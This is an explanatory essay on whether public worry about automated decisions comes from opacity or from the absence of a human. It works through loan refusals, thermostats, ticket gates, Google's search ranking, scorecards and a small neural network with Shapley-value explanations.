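# Is it opacity or automation that worries people about AI decisions?

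## What is an automated decision, and what does the claim about opacity say?

An automated decision is one that a machine makes about a person or a thing without a human judging the individual case. A thermostat makes one when it switches on the heating, and so does a bank's software when it turns down a credit card application. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists benefit claims, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit among the areas where organisations now rely on such systems.

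Some automated decisions alarm people and others pass without notice. A common explanation for the difference is opacity, meaning that nobody can find out why a machine made a decision, such as refusing a loan. On this account, few people would object to automation if everybody understood how the machine reached its decisions. The main rival explanation is that people object to the absence of a human, and would still object if the decision were fully explained. Testing these explanations against each other requires careful definitions, because "automated", "opaque" and "human involvement" can each mean several things.

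### What a machine can automate

Automation does not require AI. The EDPS counts software that runs on predefined rules or programmed logic as automation, along with machine learning. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses a wider definition that includes any computational system that automates even part of a decision about people. This definition suits a study of who holds power, but it is too wide for testing whether people mind that no human is involved, because it groups a ruling by a judge who consulted a risk score with a refusal that no human saw.

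A score can contribute to a human decision or produce an automated one. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that many classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) compute a score for each case, then compare it with a cut-off. If a bank's staff weigh the score against the rest of an applicant's file, a human makes the decision. If the bank refuses everybody below the cut-off, the machine determines the outcome, since whoever chose the cut-off did not judge any individual case. The law may place the automated decision earlier in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the SCHUFA case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

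Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three kinds of automation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their 2023 textbook on fairness and machine learning. The simplest is a rule-based system, which applies conditions that people wrote in advance. For example, a benefits agency might translate its eligibility policy into software, or an employer might have a program reject every applicant who lacks a stated qualification.

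When nobody has written down the rules for a decision, an organisation can use a machine-learned model, which learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs rather than having a programmer specify this. Such a model can be trained to copy human judgements. For example, a school whose teachers grade essays by their own sense of quality can train a model on their past grades and use it to grade new essays. The model may match the teachers' grades fairly well but reach them differently. It might reward sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking whether the argument holds together.

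Another use is to predict an outcome, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization. A university picks a target, say the average grade an applicant would earn if admitted. It uses data on past students to set how much each fact about an applicant counts, then admits the highest scorers. People still argue, but mostly about the choice of target, whereas an admissions committee would once have argued about how much weight to give character or hardship.

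Opacity and automation do not always occur together in these cases. If a model extracts a scoring rule from data, a lender could print the rule on a card and have clerks add up the points. A bank can keep even a three-line rule secret. Rule-based software can also remove discretion, the power to depart from a rule because of the facts of a case, since its designers must decide beforehand which facts will count. An applicant can fully understand such a rule and still resent that nobody could make an exception, which is one reason to take the rival explanation seriously.

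### Opaque to whom?

A system is opaque to someone who cannot find out or understand why it produced an output, so opacity is always relative to a person. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not then know all of the system's epistemically relevant elements. For Zednik, an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the output, and different agents need different elements.

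He illustrates this with a bank's system for assessing loan risk, using roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018). The teller who types in the applicant's income is an operator, and needs to know what the fields mean and which output to send to the back office, where an employee uses it to decide on the loan. The developer needs to know which internal variables to change when the model goes wrong. A regulator's examiner wants to know whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law. The applicant is the subject of the decision. A printout of the model's parameters might be just what the developer wanted, but it would not tell the applicant why she was refused a loan.

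Taken literally, Humphreys's condition is very demanding, since hardly any passenger knows every relevant element of a ticket gate. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, argues that people ask for less. Someone who asks "why?" after a refusal wants a justification, meaning reasons that could support the refusal, and people demand more or less justification depending on the stakes. Müller also separates opacity that the bank could remove if it chose from opacity that the bank's own experts cannot overcome. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that are opaque in principle from those that are opaque only in practice, for instance to users without technical training.

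For a test of the opacity claim, a decision counts as understandable, roughly, if the person it is about has the reasons for it in terms she can follow. With a machine-learned model, those reasons often come from a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards without reading it from the model's own workings. The account may be inaccurate, and the person usually cannot check it.

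### How much of a human?

Human involvement, meaning a person's part in deciding the individual case, comes in degrees. At the highest level, a human decides, perhaps with a machine's advice. At the next, the machine proposes an outcome and a human must approve it. Below that, a human only monitors the system and may step in, or reviews a case only when its subject asks. At the lowest level, no human takes part. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) describes a similar scale for AI decisions, running from approval through veto and observation to the option of requesting the decision, and then to full autonomy.

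The biggest difference between levels of human involvement is between approving a decision and monitoring it. Baum and Laux compare a required approval to a gate, because the process yields no decision without the human's contribution. A veto is more like a switch, because the decision goes through by default and the human can only divert it. A supervisor who lets a refusal stand makes no causal difference to it, even though she would have stopped a defective one. A monitored refusal is therefore still an automated decision unless the supervisor intervenes. So is a refusal that a human would have reviewed on request, but nobody requested a review.

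Human approval can also be a formality. The EDPS warns that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. "Adding a human" can therefore mean anything from a loan officer who decides freely to a clerk who confirms hundreds of outputs a day, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

### Two hypotheses and a grid

The opacity hypothesis is that making a fully automated decision understandable removes most of the worry about it. The human-absence hypothesis is that adding a human removes most of the worry, even if the decision is no easier to understand. We can compare the two hypotheses using four versions of one loan refusal, with the same applicant, amount and outcome in each.

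| | A human decides | No human takes part |
|---|---|---|
| **Understandable** | A loan officer reads the file and refuses. The letter explains that the co-applicant's income is too low, and that $800 a month would have been enough. | A model refuses. The letter gives the same reason and the same figure. |
| **Opaque** | A loan officer reads the file and refuses. The letter gives no reason, and the applicant cannot find one out. | A model refuses. The letter gives no reason, and the applicant cannot find one out. |

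Suppose people rate their worry at 8 out of 10 for the opaque model and 2 for the officer who gives reasons, a difference of six points. If the opacity hypothesis is right, giving the model's reasons while still keeping humans out should remove more than three of those points. If the human-absence hypothesis is right, replacing the model with an officer who gives no reasons should remove more than three. If worry about the model stays at 7 once its reasons are known, the opacity hypothesis is wrong, even if many people tell pollsters they want explanations.

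Although the hypotheses are rivals, both would be true if either giving reasons or involving a human were enough by itself to reduce worry. They would both be false if worry fell only when a decision came with both, or if all four versions bothered people equally because they dislike the refusal itself.

Many experiments measure ratings of fairness, which are related to worry but not the same. The fairness gap is the difference between how fair people rate a procedure run by a human and a similar one run by a machine. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to prefer a human's decision or forecast to a machine's even when the machine does as well or better. Both terms describe a preference without specifying its cause. If the fairness gap closes once the officer and the model both give reasons, explanation has had the effect the opacity hypothesis predicts. If the gap stays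 as wide, people object to something about the machine that explanation doesn't address.

Researchers have tested parts of this grid. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) describes an experiment in which either a human or an automated system refuses a loan, with one of four styles of explanation. The most basic style listed the facts about the applicant; others added how much each fact mattered, or small changes that would have reversed the refusal. The pilot, with 58 participants, ran only the automated half. For *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2022), the same team recruited 200 people and told half of them that a human had decided and half that an automated system had, with identical explanations. The $800 figure in the grid comes from this second study. It isolates the effect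 of who decides, but it covers only the understandable row, so it cannot show how much worry the explanations had already removed.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, came closer to the full grid. They gave 267 participants descriptions of a loan procedure, and independently varied whether it included explanations and whether it included human oversight. But the human in their study looks for mistakes in an algorithm's decisions, and so is less involved than the loan officer.

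### Other things that could be causing the worry

A comparison between cells can mislead if something besides the reasons or the human also changes, and the obvious candidate is the stakes. People meet simple machines at ticket barriers and machine-learned ones in credit and policing, so when they compare the two from everyday experience, they are comparing a missed train with a lost home. Yurrita and colleagues tested the effect of stakes by asking some participants about a loan for a holiday and others about a loan for a house.

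Error rates are harder to hold constant, because participants bring their own assumptions. Someone who reads "a computer decided" may assume that computers make more mistakes than loan officers, or fewer, and answer accordingly. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment that gave participants some of this information by showing those in its unbiased condition that the algorithm's error rates were very similar across demographic groups. The experimenters also varied whether participants passed or failed the algorithm's test, since people tend to judge a procedure by how it treated them. For the same reason, all four cells of the grid contain a refusal.

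People may also worry about scale. A loan officer with a mistaken idea wrongs only her own applicants, but the same mistake in a model can affect applicants at every branch on the same day. Someone could fear this without caring whether the model is opaque or whether a human makes the decision, and an experiment about a single refusal would probably not detect that fear.

Recourse, a practical way for the affected person to challenge a decision or change its outcome, is probably the hardest of these to separate from the others. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that an applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in her credit file, but may have no equivalent opportunity in an automated process. So a human who listens also provides recourse. An explanation does too, in part, because people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can contest it effectively, as Yurrita and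 colleagues point out. If people worry less after either change, recourse could be the real cause. Yurrita and colleagues therefore varied the right to contest separately in their experiment.

People may also distrust the institution more than its software. If a bank could give an applicant its reasons but declines to, the applicant's complaint is with the bank. Automation can also give new institutions a role in decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt cite COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for US courts. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that the state had previously held. Someone could understand every line of the software and still object to a private company having that influence.

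### Causes and justifications

What causes people's worry is a separate question from what would justify it, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar distinction about legitimacy. A decision-maker has descriptive legitimacy if the public believes it is entitled to its power, and normative legitimacy if it meets the moral conditions for holding that power. The two often go together, but the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the public to make this mistake more often with automated systems, partly because people stop questioning what they use every day and partly because computation looks objective.

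Experiments and surveys can find out why people worry about a loan refusal that came without reasons or without a human. They can't settle whether the bank has wronged the applicant, which depends on what it owes her. If explanations calmed nearly everybody, opacity would be the main cause of the worry, but the explanations might be false and the calm misplaced. The bank might also owe its applicants reasons even if explanations calmed nobody. Similarly, people may not notice the loss of human discretion until their own case is unusual. Yurrita and colleagues note that a procedure can also be fair by some objective standard and still seem unfair to the people subject to it.

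## Why do thermostats, ticket gates and search rankings cause so little alarm?

Thermostats, ticket gates and search engines all make automated decisions, and most people use them without worrying about it, so automation alone isn't enough to cause alarm. Nor is opacity, since people who use search engines can't find out exactly why one page ranks above another. How each system works and what happens when it goes wrong help explain the lack of alarm.

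### Thermostats and ticket gates

A simple thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room falls below 19.5 degrees and off when it rises above 20.5. Between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it was, so at 20 degrees the heating is on if the room is warming up and off if it is cooling down. This gap stops the boiler from turning on and off every few moments, as it would if the thermostat switched at exactly 20.

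The occupant can understand why a thermostat turned the heating on without knowing anything about the wiring: the room had dropped below 19.5 degrees. Nobody decides each time the heating switches on or off, but she chose the target temperature and can change it whenever she likes. If the thermostat fails, she soon feels cold and can turn the dial or call an engineer.

A ticket gate applies its rules to a person. It typically opens only if the ticket is valid, covers the station's zone, and can be used at that time of day. An off-peak ticket for the right zone fails at 8 a.m., and the passenger can work out why from the ticket's conditions.

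Gates sometimes refuse people wrongly, for instance because a ticket's magnetic strip is damaged. The passenger notices at once because the gate stays closed. At a staffed station she can show her ticket to an attendant, who opens a side gate. The attendant also has discretion, and might let through a traveller who bought a ticket for the wrong day by mistake. If nobody is there, a passenger with a valid ticket may have to buy a second one and claim a refund.

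Other railway systems also combine a simple rule with human checks. Maria Price, a rail policy expert writing in Global Railway Review, describes sensors that detect cigarette smoke in train lavatories, set off an alarm and stop the train. The train manager and driver make further checks by radio before the train moves again.

People's acceptance of thermostats and ticket gates fits both hypotheses. The rules are clear, as the opacity hypothesis would predict, and people can turn the dial or ask the attendant, as the human-absence hypothesis would predict. Both hypotheses could also be wrong, because people may just not mind much about a chilly room or a missed train. Search is harder for either to explain, because it is opaque and automated, yet part of daily life.

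### PageRank, a ranking rule anyone can check

Google's founders published their original method in 1998. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (Brin and Page, 2012, a reprint) describes PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others.

They explain the score by imagining a "random surfer", who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the probability that the surfer is there. In its standard form, the formula for a page *p* is:

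PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(*q*₁)/L(*q*₁) + … + PR(*q*ₙ)/L(*q*ₙ)]

*N* is the number of pages, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the pages that link to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. The damping factor *d*, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85, is the probability that the surfer follows a link rather than jumping. In their paper, they write the first term as 1 − *d*, without dividing by *N*. This makes every score *N* times larger, so the scores don't add up to one, contrary to what they wrote, but the order of the pages stays the same.

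Consider a web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With *d* at 0.85, the first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the formula gives three equations:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

The solution is about 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores much higher because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A. B gets only half of what A passes on.

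The owner of page B can therefore get a complete explanation of why her page came last, including what would change the result. If C also linked to B, B's score would rise to about 0.333 and overtake A's, which would fall to 0.234. This explanation is as good as the one the loan applicant got when the bank told her what income would have been enough. No human took part in the ranking, and nobody could have calculated the scores by hand for the 26 million pages Brin and Page mention, but anyone could learn the rule.

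But even in 1998, PageRank was only one of the factors Google used to order results. Google also looked at the position, font size and capitalization of words, how close together the search terms were, and the text of links to the page. Brin and Page acknowledged that combining these was difficult and involved "many tunable parameters". A site owner who understood PageRank perfectly still couldn't have predicted her site's place in the results without knowing those settings.

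### How ranking became secret and partly learned

Google's public guide to its ranking systems lists PageRank as a core system, although the company has changed how PageRank works. The guide also lists machine-learned systems such as RankBrain, which relates words to concepts, and BERT, which interprets combinations of words. It explains what each system is for but doesn't give the weights a site owner would need to calculate her site's position.

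More detail came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Google engineer Pandu Nayak explained the system to James Allan, an expert in the case, and notes of their call became a court exhibit (US Department of Justice, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak*, 2025). Google uses more than 100 measurements relevant to ranking, called raw signals. One of them, Navboost, records how often users who make a given search click on a given page, using the latest 13 months of data. Google adds up the logarithms of the raw signals, with different weights, to form a smaller number of top-level signals, then combines those into the score that orders the results. It designs each signal so that an increase consistently moves a page's ranking in one direction, which makes the signal's effect easier to follow.

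Google ranks search results partly with machine-learned models. According to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, an article on Nayak's trial testimony, Google first uses a set of signals to narrow tens of thousands of pages to several hundred, then applies machine learning. One learned system, RankEmbed, turns the search and each page into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. Nayak told Allan that it is very fast and does well on common searches but can do poorly on rare ones. An internal document from Google (2023) lists RankBrain, RankEmbed and another model, DeepRank, among the many ranking systems that depend on the company's logs of how people use search.

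Google has tried to keep most of this understandable to its own staff. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records that Hyung-Jin Kim, another engineer, told Allan that almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank was "hand-crafted". For most signals, engineers fit a curve to data such as page content, clicks and the judgements of human raters, then work out the thresholds, so they can see what to fix if something breaks. Kim considered Microsoft's more complex learned systems hard to repair by contrast. He was describing a competitor, in a call that Google's lawyers attended, so his comparison needs some caution. But his account of Google's methods shows that a signal can be fitted to data and still make sense to the people who maintain it.

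Search is opaque to outsiders mostly because Google keeps how it works secret. Nayak showed Allan an internal tool that breaks down each result's score by top-level signal and compares any two results. A business that wanted to know why a competitor ranked above it would find the tool very useful, but it is for Google's engineers.

Secrecy protects Google's lead over competitors, and it also makes ranking rules harder for site owners to exploit. When links were a strong sign of quality, advertisers built large sites full of useless articles, known as content farms, to attract visitors from search. Kim recalled that some paid students 50 cents an article. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* reports that Google argued on appeal that if it shared data such as its spam scores, spammers could reverse-engineer some of its algorithms. If Google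 is right, full disclosure would make the ranking easier to understand but also worse.

The opacity may also be shifting from a kind Google could remove towards a kind that even its own engineers can't overcome. Nayak told Allan that Google was rethinking search from the ground up to give large language models a more prominent role. Google seems aware of the problem, since Kim described eDeepRank, a system that tries to break a language model's signals into more transparent components.

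### What the three systems have in common

Search affects the people who use it differently from the businesses that it ranks, so the table separates them.

| | Thermostat | Ticket gate | Search, for the person searching | Search, for a ranked business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understandability** | High: one target and two cut-offs | High: the conditions of the ticket | Low: only general principles are public | Low: the exact signals and weights are secret |
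| **Human involvement** | The occupant sets the target | Staff can overrule the gate | The searcher chooses which result to open | Engineers adjust the system, but rarely judge one site |
| **Stakes** | Some discomfort | A delay or an extra fare | Usually a little wasted time | Customers and income |
| **Visibility of error** | High: the room feels wrong | High: the gate stays shut | Low: a missing page goes unnoticed | Mixed: a fall in visitors is obvious, but not whether it was a mistake |
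| **Recourse** | Turn the dial | Attendant, side gate or refund | Reword the search or use another engine | Weak: few effective ways to complain |
| **Whose goal it serves** | The occupant's | Mainly the operator's | The searcher's and the search company's | The searcher's and the search company's |

A search ranking works more like advice than a decision, because the person searching chooses which links to open and can search again if none of them helps. That makes search a better test of the opacity hypothesis than of the human-absence hypothesis. Millions of people rely on rankings they can't explain, and few of them seem to mind, so opacity by itself does not cause much alarm when the stakes are low and trying again is easy.

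People may also stay calm partly because they don't notice mistakes. A searcher who never sees the best page for her question doesn't know that she missed it. Before Google had any advertisers, Brin and Page warned that a search engine could slightly raise the results of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, and that this would be very hard to detect. They also found that one major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when they searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. They could spot the omission only because they already knew which page should appear.

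People do object when a mistake in search results is both visible and offensive. Nayak mentioned reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was a Holocaust denier's page. Google then changed its ranking to put reliable results first. People could see that the result was wrong without understanding the ranking signals.

### The people who did complain about search

Search rankings have had critics for decades. In 2000, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* that search engines tended to favour popular, wealthy and powerful sites. They wanted search companies to disclose the rules they used, but their underlying concern was who would be heard on the web. An engine that openly favoured wealthy sites would have met the demand for disclosure without addressing that concern.

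Frank Pasquale, a law professor, put more emphasis on secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He argued that companies in search, finance and reputation scoring learn a great deal about people while hiding their own methods behind trade secrecy and technical complexity. He didn't think disclosure was enough, and also wanted to return some responsibility from algorithms to people, even if this slowed ordinary transactions. His criticism therefore supports both the opacity and automation hypotheses to some extent.

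In an earlier scandal, Brin and Page recall, a search engine called OpenText reportedly sold companies top places in the results for particular searches. There was an uproar, and OpenText did not survive as a search engine. Brin and Page thought selling places was worse than ordinary advertising because users couldn't tell which sites deserved their place and which had paid for it. Secrecy made the practice harder to spot, but people were angry that the ranking favoured the highest bidder while appearing to be for users' benefit.

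The businesses being ranked have more at stake than searchers do, and they complain more about opacity. Firms told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that sudden, unexplained ranking changes had held them back from investing, according to *UK forces Google to open up search data and make rankings fairer* (Biçer, 2026). LBC's *Google must ‘improve transparency and fairness’ of search results, says CMA* adds that firms had too little notice of changes and no effective way to raise concerns. Google handles more than 90% of UK searches, so a firm that loses its place there can't easily find the same customers elsewhere. Google replied that its rankings were already fair and transparent.

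In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including those in its AI-generated summaries. Google must also be more open about how rankings work, warn businesses of significant changes and give them a way to complain. It has six months to comply. The order does not require Google to publish its algorithm (Search Engine Journal, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*).

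The EU had already chosen partial disclosure. Its Regulation 2019/1150 required search engines to describe publicly, in plain language, the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. It did not require them to reveal their algorithms, or information that would help people manipulate results in ways that harm consumers. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, similarly requires online platforms that recommend or rank content to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters they use and any options users have to change them. A business can learn from such a description that links and page quality matter, but not why its own ranking fell.

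None of these rules requires a human to rank the results, and the British firms didn't ask for one in their reported complaints. This is some evidence for the opacity hypothesis among people who depend on rankings for their income. The evidence is limited because the firms also wanted notice and recourse, and because nobody could seriously ask for human editors to order hundreds of billions of pages. The firms might still prefer a human to hear their complaints.

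### Changing one feature at a time

Because these systems differ in so many ways, a fairer comparison is to change one of them slightly and consider whether people would start to worry. The easiest feature to change is how a thermostat chooses the temperature. A learning thermostat, such as Google's Nest, sets its heating schedule from the occupant's habits. She may no longer know why the heating came on at 5:40 a.m., but she can still turn it down, and a mistake does as little harm as before.

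There is little sign that this sort of opacity bothers people. Price makes a similar observation about travel apps that learn passengers' habits to recommend routes. She notes that users may not know how these apps process their data, but that there were no known complaints about the lack of transparency. This is weak evidence, and she thinks the security of passengers' data is probably the greater risk. Still, the lack of complaints fits the pattern of people tolerating an opaque system when its mistakes do them little harm.

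An energy company can also control a thermostat. In *Everyday Automation* (Pink, Berg and colleagues, 2022), Julia Velkova, Dick Magnusson and Harald Rohracher study an experiment in the Swedish ski resort of Åre. The local heating company, Jämtkraft, worked with a thermostat maker, Ngenic, to equip 37 buildings belonging to 21 volunteers. Jämtkraft wanted to burn less fossil fuel when demand was high, such as when people shower in the morning. The system could warm a building slightly before demand peaked, then let it cool during the peak.

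Participants could choose a temperature between 12 and 24 degrees in an app, but the terms of service let Ngenic adjust the heating to suit the energy system as long as this did not affect comfort "in a meaningful way". Ngenic acknowledged that its customers' interests could conflict with the needs of the energy system, and it aimed for customers not to notice when it took control.

The six owners whom Velkova and colleagues interviewed were mostly untroubled. One had set the temperature to about 21 degrees and never changed the settings again. Another liked being able to warm the house before travelling up from Stockholm. A third wondered whether adjusting the thermostats at home still made a difference, which is a reasonable question when two parties control the system, but didn't describe it as a serious worry.

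This is a small study of volunteers who received free equipment, and the experiment changed several features together, including who controlled the heating, whose goal it served and who received the data. Its designers also tried to make the changes imperceptible, so the owners' calm doesn't show that they would have accepted the arrangement if it had left them cold. If Jämtkraft had let a house fall to 15 degrees on a winter night, the occupants would probably have wanted control of the heating back, even if a clear message had explained that the reason was peak demand.

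The stakes rise further if a ticket gate recognises passengers' faces and charges their accounts. The fare rules could stay the same, and the gate could still display a message that no matching account was found. But if a passenger did have an account, she and the attendant might be unable to find out why the gate had failed to recognise her. The attendant could check her phone and let her through, so the error need not inconvenience her more than a damaged ticket would. Any extra alarm might come from the operator's new ability to record where each passenger goes. Neither explaining how the face matching works nor placing a human beside every gate would remove that worry.

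Now suppose the gate ignores faces but refuses passengers whom a model rates as likely to cause trouble. A woman with a valid ticket finds the gate closed because her risk score is 74 and the limit is 70. She has broken no rule, and buying another ticket won't help. If automation is what worries people, the operator could keep the score secret but station an attendant there with the power to let her through. If the worry is opacity, it could remove the attendant and publish the full scoring rule. Publishing the rule would give her a complete explanation, but if she learned that 30 of her points came from living in a particular district, she might well be angrier.

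## What makes a machine-learned decision hard to understand?

The operator of a risk-scoring gate can publish its rule only if somebody can write it in a form that passengers could understand. This is easy for an ordinary ticket gate but may be impossible for a machine-learned model. The reasons matter to the opacity hypothesis because an explanation can remove one kind of opacity and leave another.

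### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity. The most familiar is secrecy, as when Google doesn't disclose its ranking weights. Another is a lack of technical skill. If a bank published its software, most applicants still couldn't read it. The hardest to remove is a mismatch between how learned models work and how people reason. A model may combine thousands of facts at once, in whatever way reduces its errors on past data, without any step that a person would recognise as a reason. Even the experts who built the model may not understand how it reached a decision.

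Publishing the software would end the secrecy, and a hired expert could make up for an applicant's lack of skill, but neither would do much about the mismatch. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) adapt Burrell's list and argue that secrecy and the need for expertise have little to do with machine learning in particular. A 1973 American government report already demanded that no system of records about people exist in secret.

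In "The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines", Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue that two properties set machine-learned models apart from other ways of making decisions. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but can't see why it should hold. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. A customer could understand this rule and still not see why fruit would predict a taste in shoes.

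### A scorecard and a tiny neural network

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for facts about an applicant and add them up. Imagine a lender that approves anyone with at least 60 points, and an applicant who missed a payment last spring.

| | Points available | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $40,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Two or more years in the same job | 20 | 20 |
| Five or more years with the same bank | 10 | 10 |
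| No missed payment in the past year | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **85** | **55** |

The applicant can see on the scorecard why she was refused. The missed payment lowered her score by 30 points, and without it she would have had 85. Each line also counts for the same number of points for every applicant, so she can understand the effect of a missed payment without looking at the rest of the card.

A scorecard can be a machine-learned model. An essay in Eurozine describes a points rule its author wrote by hand in 2008 to make a Twitter program ignore spammers. Each suspicious feature, such as links in more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets, added a point, and each one the account lacked subtracted a point. Accounts with three or more points counted as spam. A machine-learned version could use the same features, with weights fitted to known examples, and be just as easy to read.

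A neural network can behave quite differently from a scorecard, even when it is tiny. Suppose a second lender looks at only two facts. The input x1 is 1 if the applicant has a credit card and 0 if she doesn't, and x2 is 1 if she has a car loan and 0 if she doesn't. The network calculates two intermediate values and then a score:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- score = h1 − 2 × h2

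The "max" turns any negative result into zero. For an applicant with both debts, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so her score is 2 − 2 = 0. The lender approves a score of 1 and refuses a score of 0.

| | No car loan (x2 = 0) | Car loan (x2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **No credit card (x1 = 0)** | Score 0: refuse | Score 1: approve |
| **Credit card (x1 = 1)** | Score 1: approve | Score 0: refuse |

A car loan raises the score from 0 to 1 for an applicant without a credit card and lowers it from 1 to 0 for an applicant with one, so its effect depends on the card. A scorecard that assigns each debt a fixed number of points could not make the same decisions. Each debt would have to add enough points for an applicant with only that debt to pass. An applicant with both would then score even higher and pass, when they should fail.

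Selbst and Barocas list four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can follow a model. In a linear model, a given change in an input always has the same effect on the output. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model makes no sudden jumps, and a model with few inputs is easier to picture than one with many. The lender's network is neither linear nor monotonic, but with two inputs there are only four cases to check. Anyone can work out by hand what it will do in each, which Selbst and Barocas treat as the minimum for understanding a model.

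After checking the four cases, a person can state the rule that the lender approves applicants who have exactly one existing debt. A plausible reason for the rule is that applicants with no debts have no record of repaying them, while those with two may be overstretched.

Suppose the arithmetic stays the same, but x1 is now 1 if the applicant's phone shows a 24-hour clock, and x2 is 1 if she applied on a Tuesday. The rule is as easy to follow as before, but it is hard to see why borrowers with just one of these features should be more reliable than borrowers with both. The relabelled network is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas doubt that insisting on causes instead of correlations would solve this problem, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. They argue that to judge such a rule, people need to know how the lender developed the model and why it made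 those choices.

### From six weights to billions

The small network has six weights, counting the four 1s that multiply the inputs and the 1 and −2 that multiply h1 and h2. Large language models have billions. Reading a billion weights at one per second, without a break, would take almost 32 years, and the reader would learn little because a weight means something only in combination with the others.

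Each intermediate value in the small network is either zero or active, and only three combinations occur: both zero, h1 active alone, and both active. The network applies a different formula to the inputs in each case, and a reader can check all three. But the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of weights. A network of the same kind with 100 intermediate values has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1 followed by 30 zeros.

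The intermediate values of a large network can also be hard to interpret. In the small network, h1 counts the applicant's debts and h2 counts any beyond the first. Nobody assigns such meanings in a large network, and training may produce some values that match no human concept. Selbst and Barocas see this as less of a problem in areas such as credit, where experts usually choose inputs with plain meanings, like length of employment. A bank's lending model could therefore be much easier to understand than the chatbot on its website.

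The people who run an inscrutable model can look up every weight, calculate the output for any input and measure how often the model is wrong. But they lack a short account of why it produced a particular output. The Eurozine essay reports that Chris Volinsky, who worked on a film recommendation system for a competition run by Netflix, confirmed that his team's program had become a black box. The final version combined more than 800 models, and he saw "no way to comprehend that fully". His team could still test its recommendations against viewers' actual ratings, but that kind of test doesn't help someone who wants to know why a bank refused her in particular.

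### Explaining the output afterwards

If nobody can read a model directly, a bank can use post-hoc explanations instead. Two common kinds are Shapley values and counterfactual explanations. The small network is a good test of both because its full rule is already known, so we can check what each explanation leaves out.

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. Applied to a model, it divides the score among the inputs. The analyst first picks a baseline, such as an applicant with neither debt, written (0,0). She then changes the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values and records how much each change moves the score. Since the result can depend on which input changes first, she averages over every possible order.

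For an applicant with both debts, (1,1), there are two orders:

- If the credit card comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the car loan then lowers it from 1 to 0.
- If the car loan comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the credit card then lowers it from 1 to 0.

Each debt contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, as Shapley values always do. But an applicant who saw two zeros would conclude that neither debt mattered, even though each debt alone raises the score by 1 and giving up either would have got her the loan.

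The values also depend on the choice of baseline. Compared with an applicant who has only a credit card, the car loan gets a value of −1 and the card gets 0. Compared with an applicant who has only a car loan, the card gets the entire negative value. All three sets of values are correct, and the bank can choose which to report.

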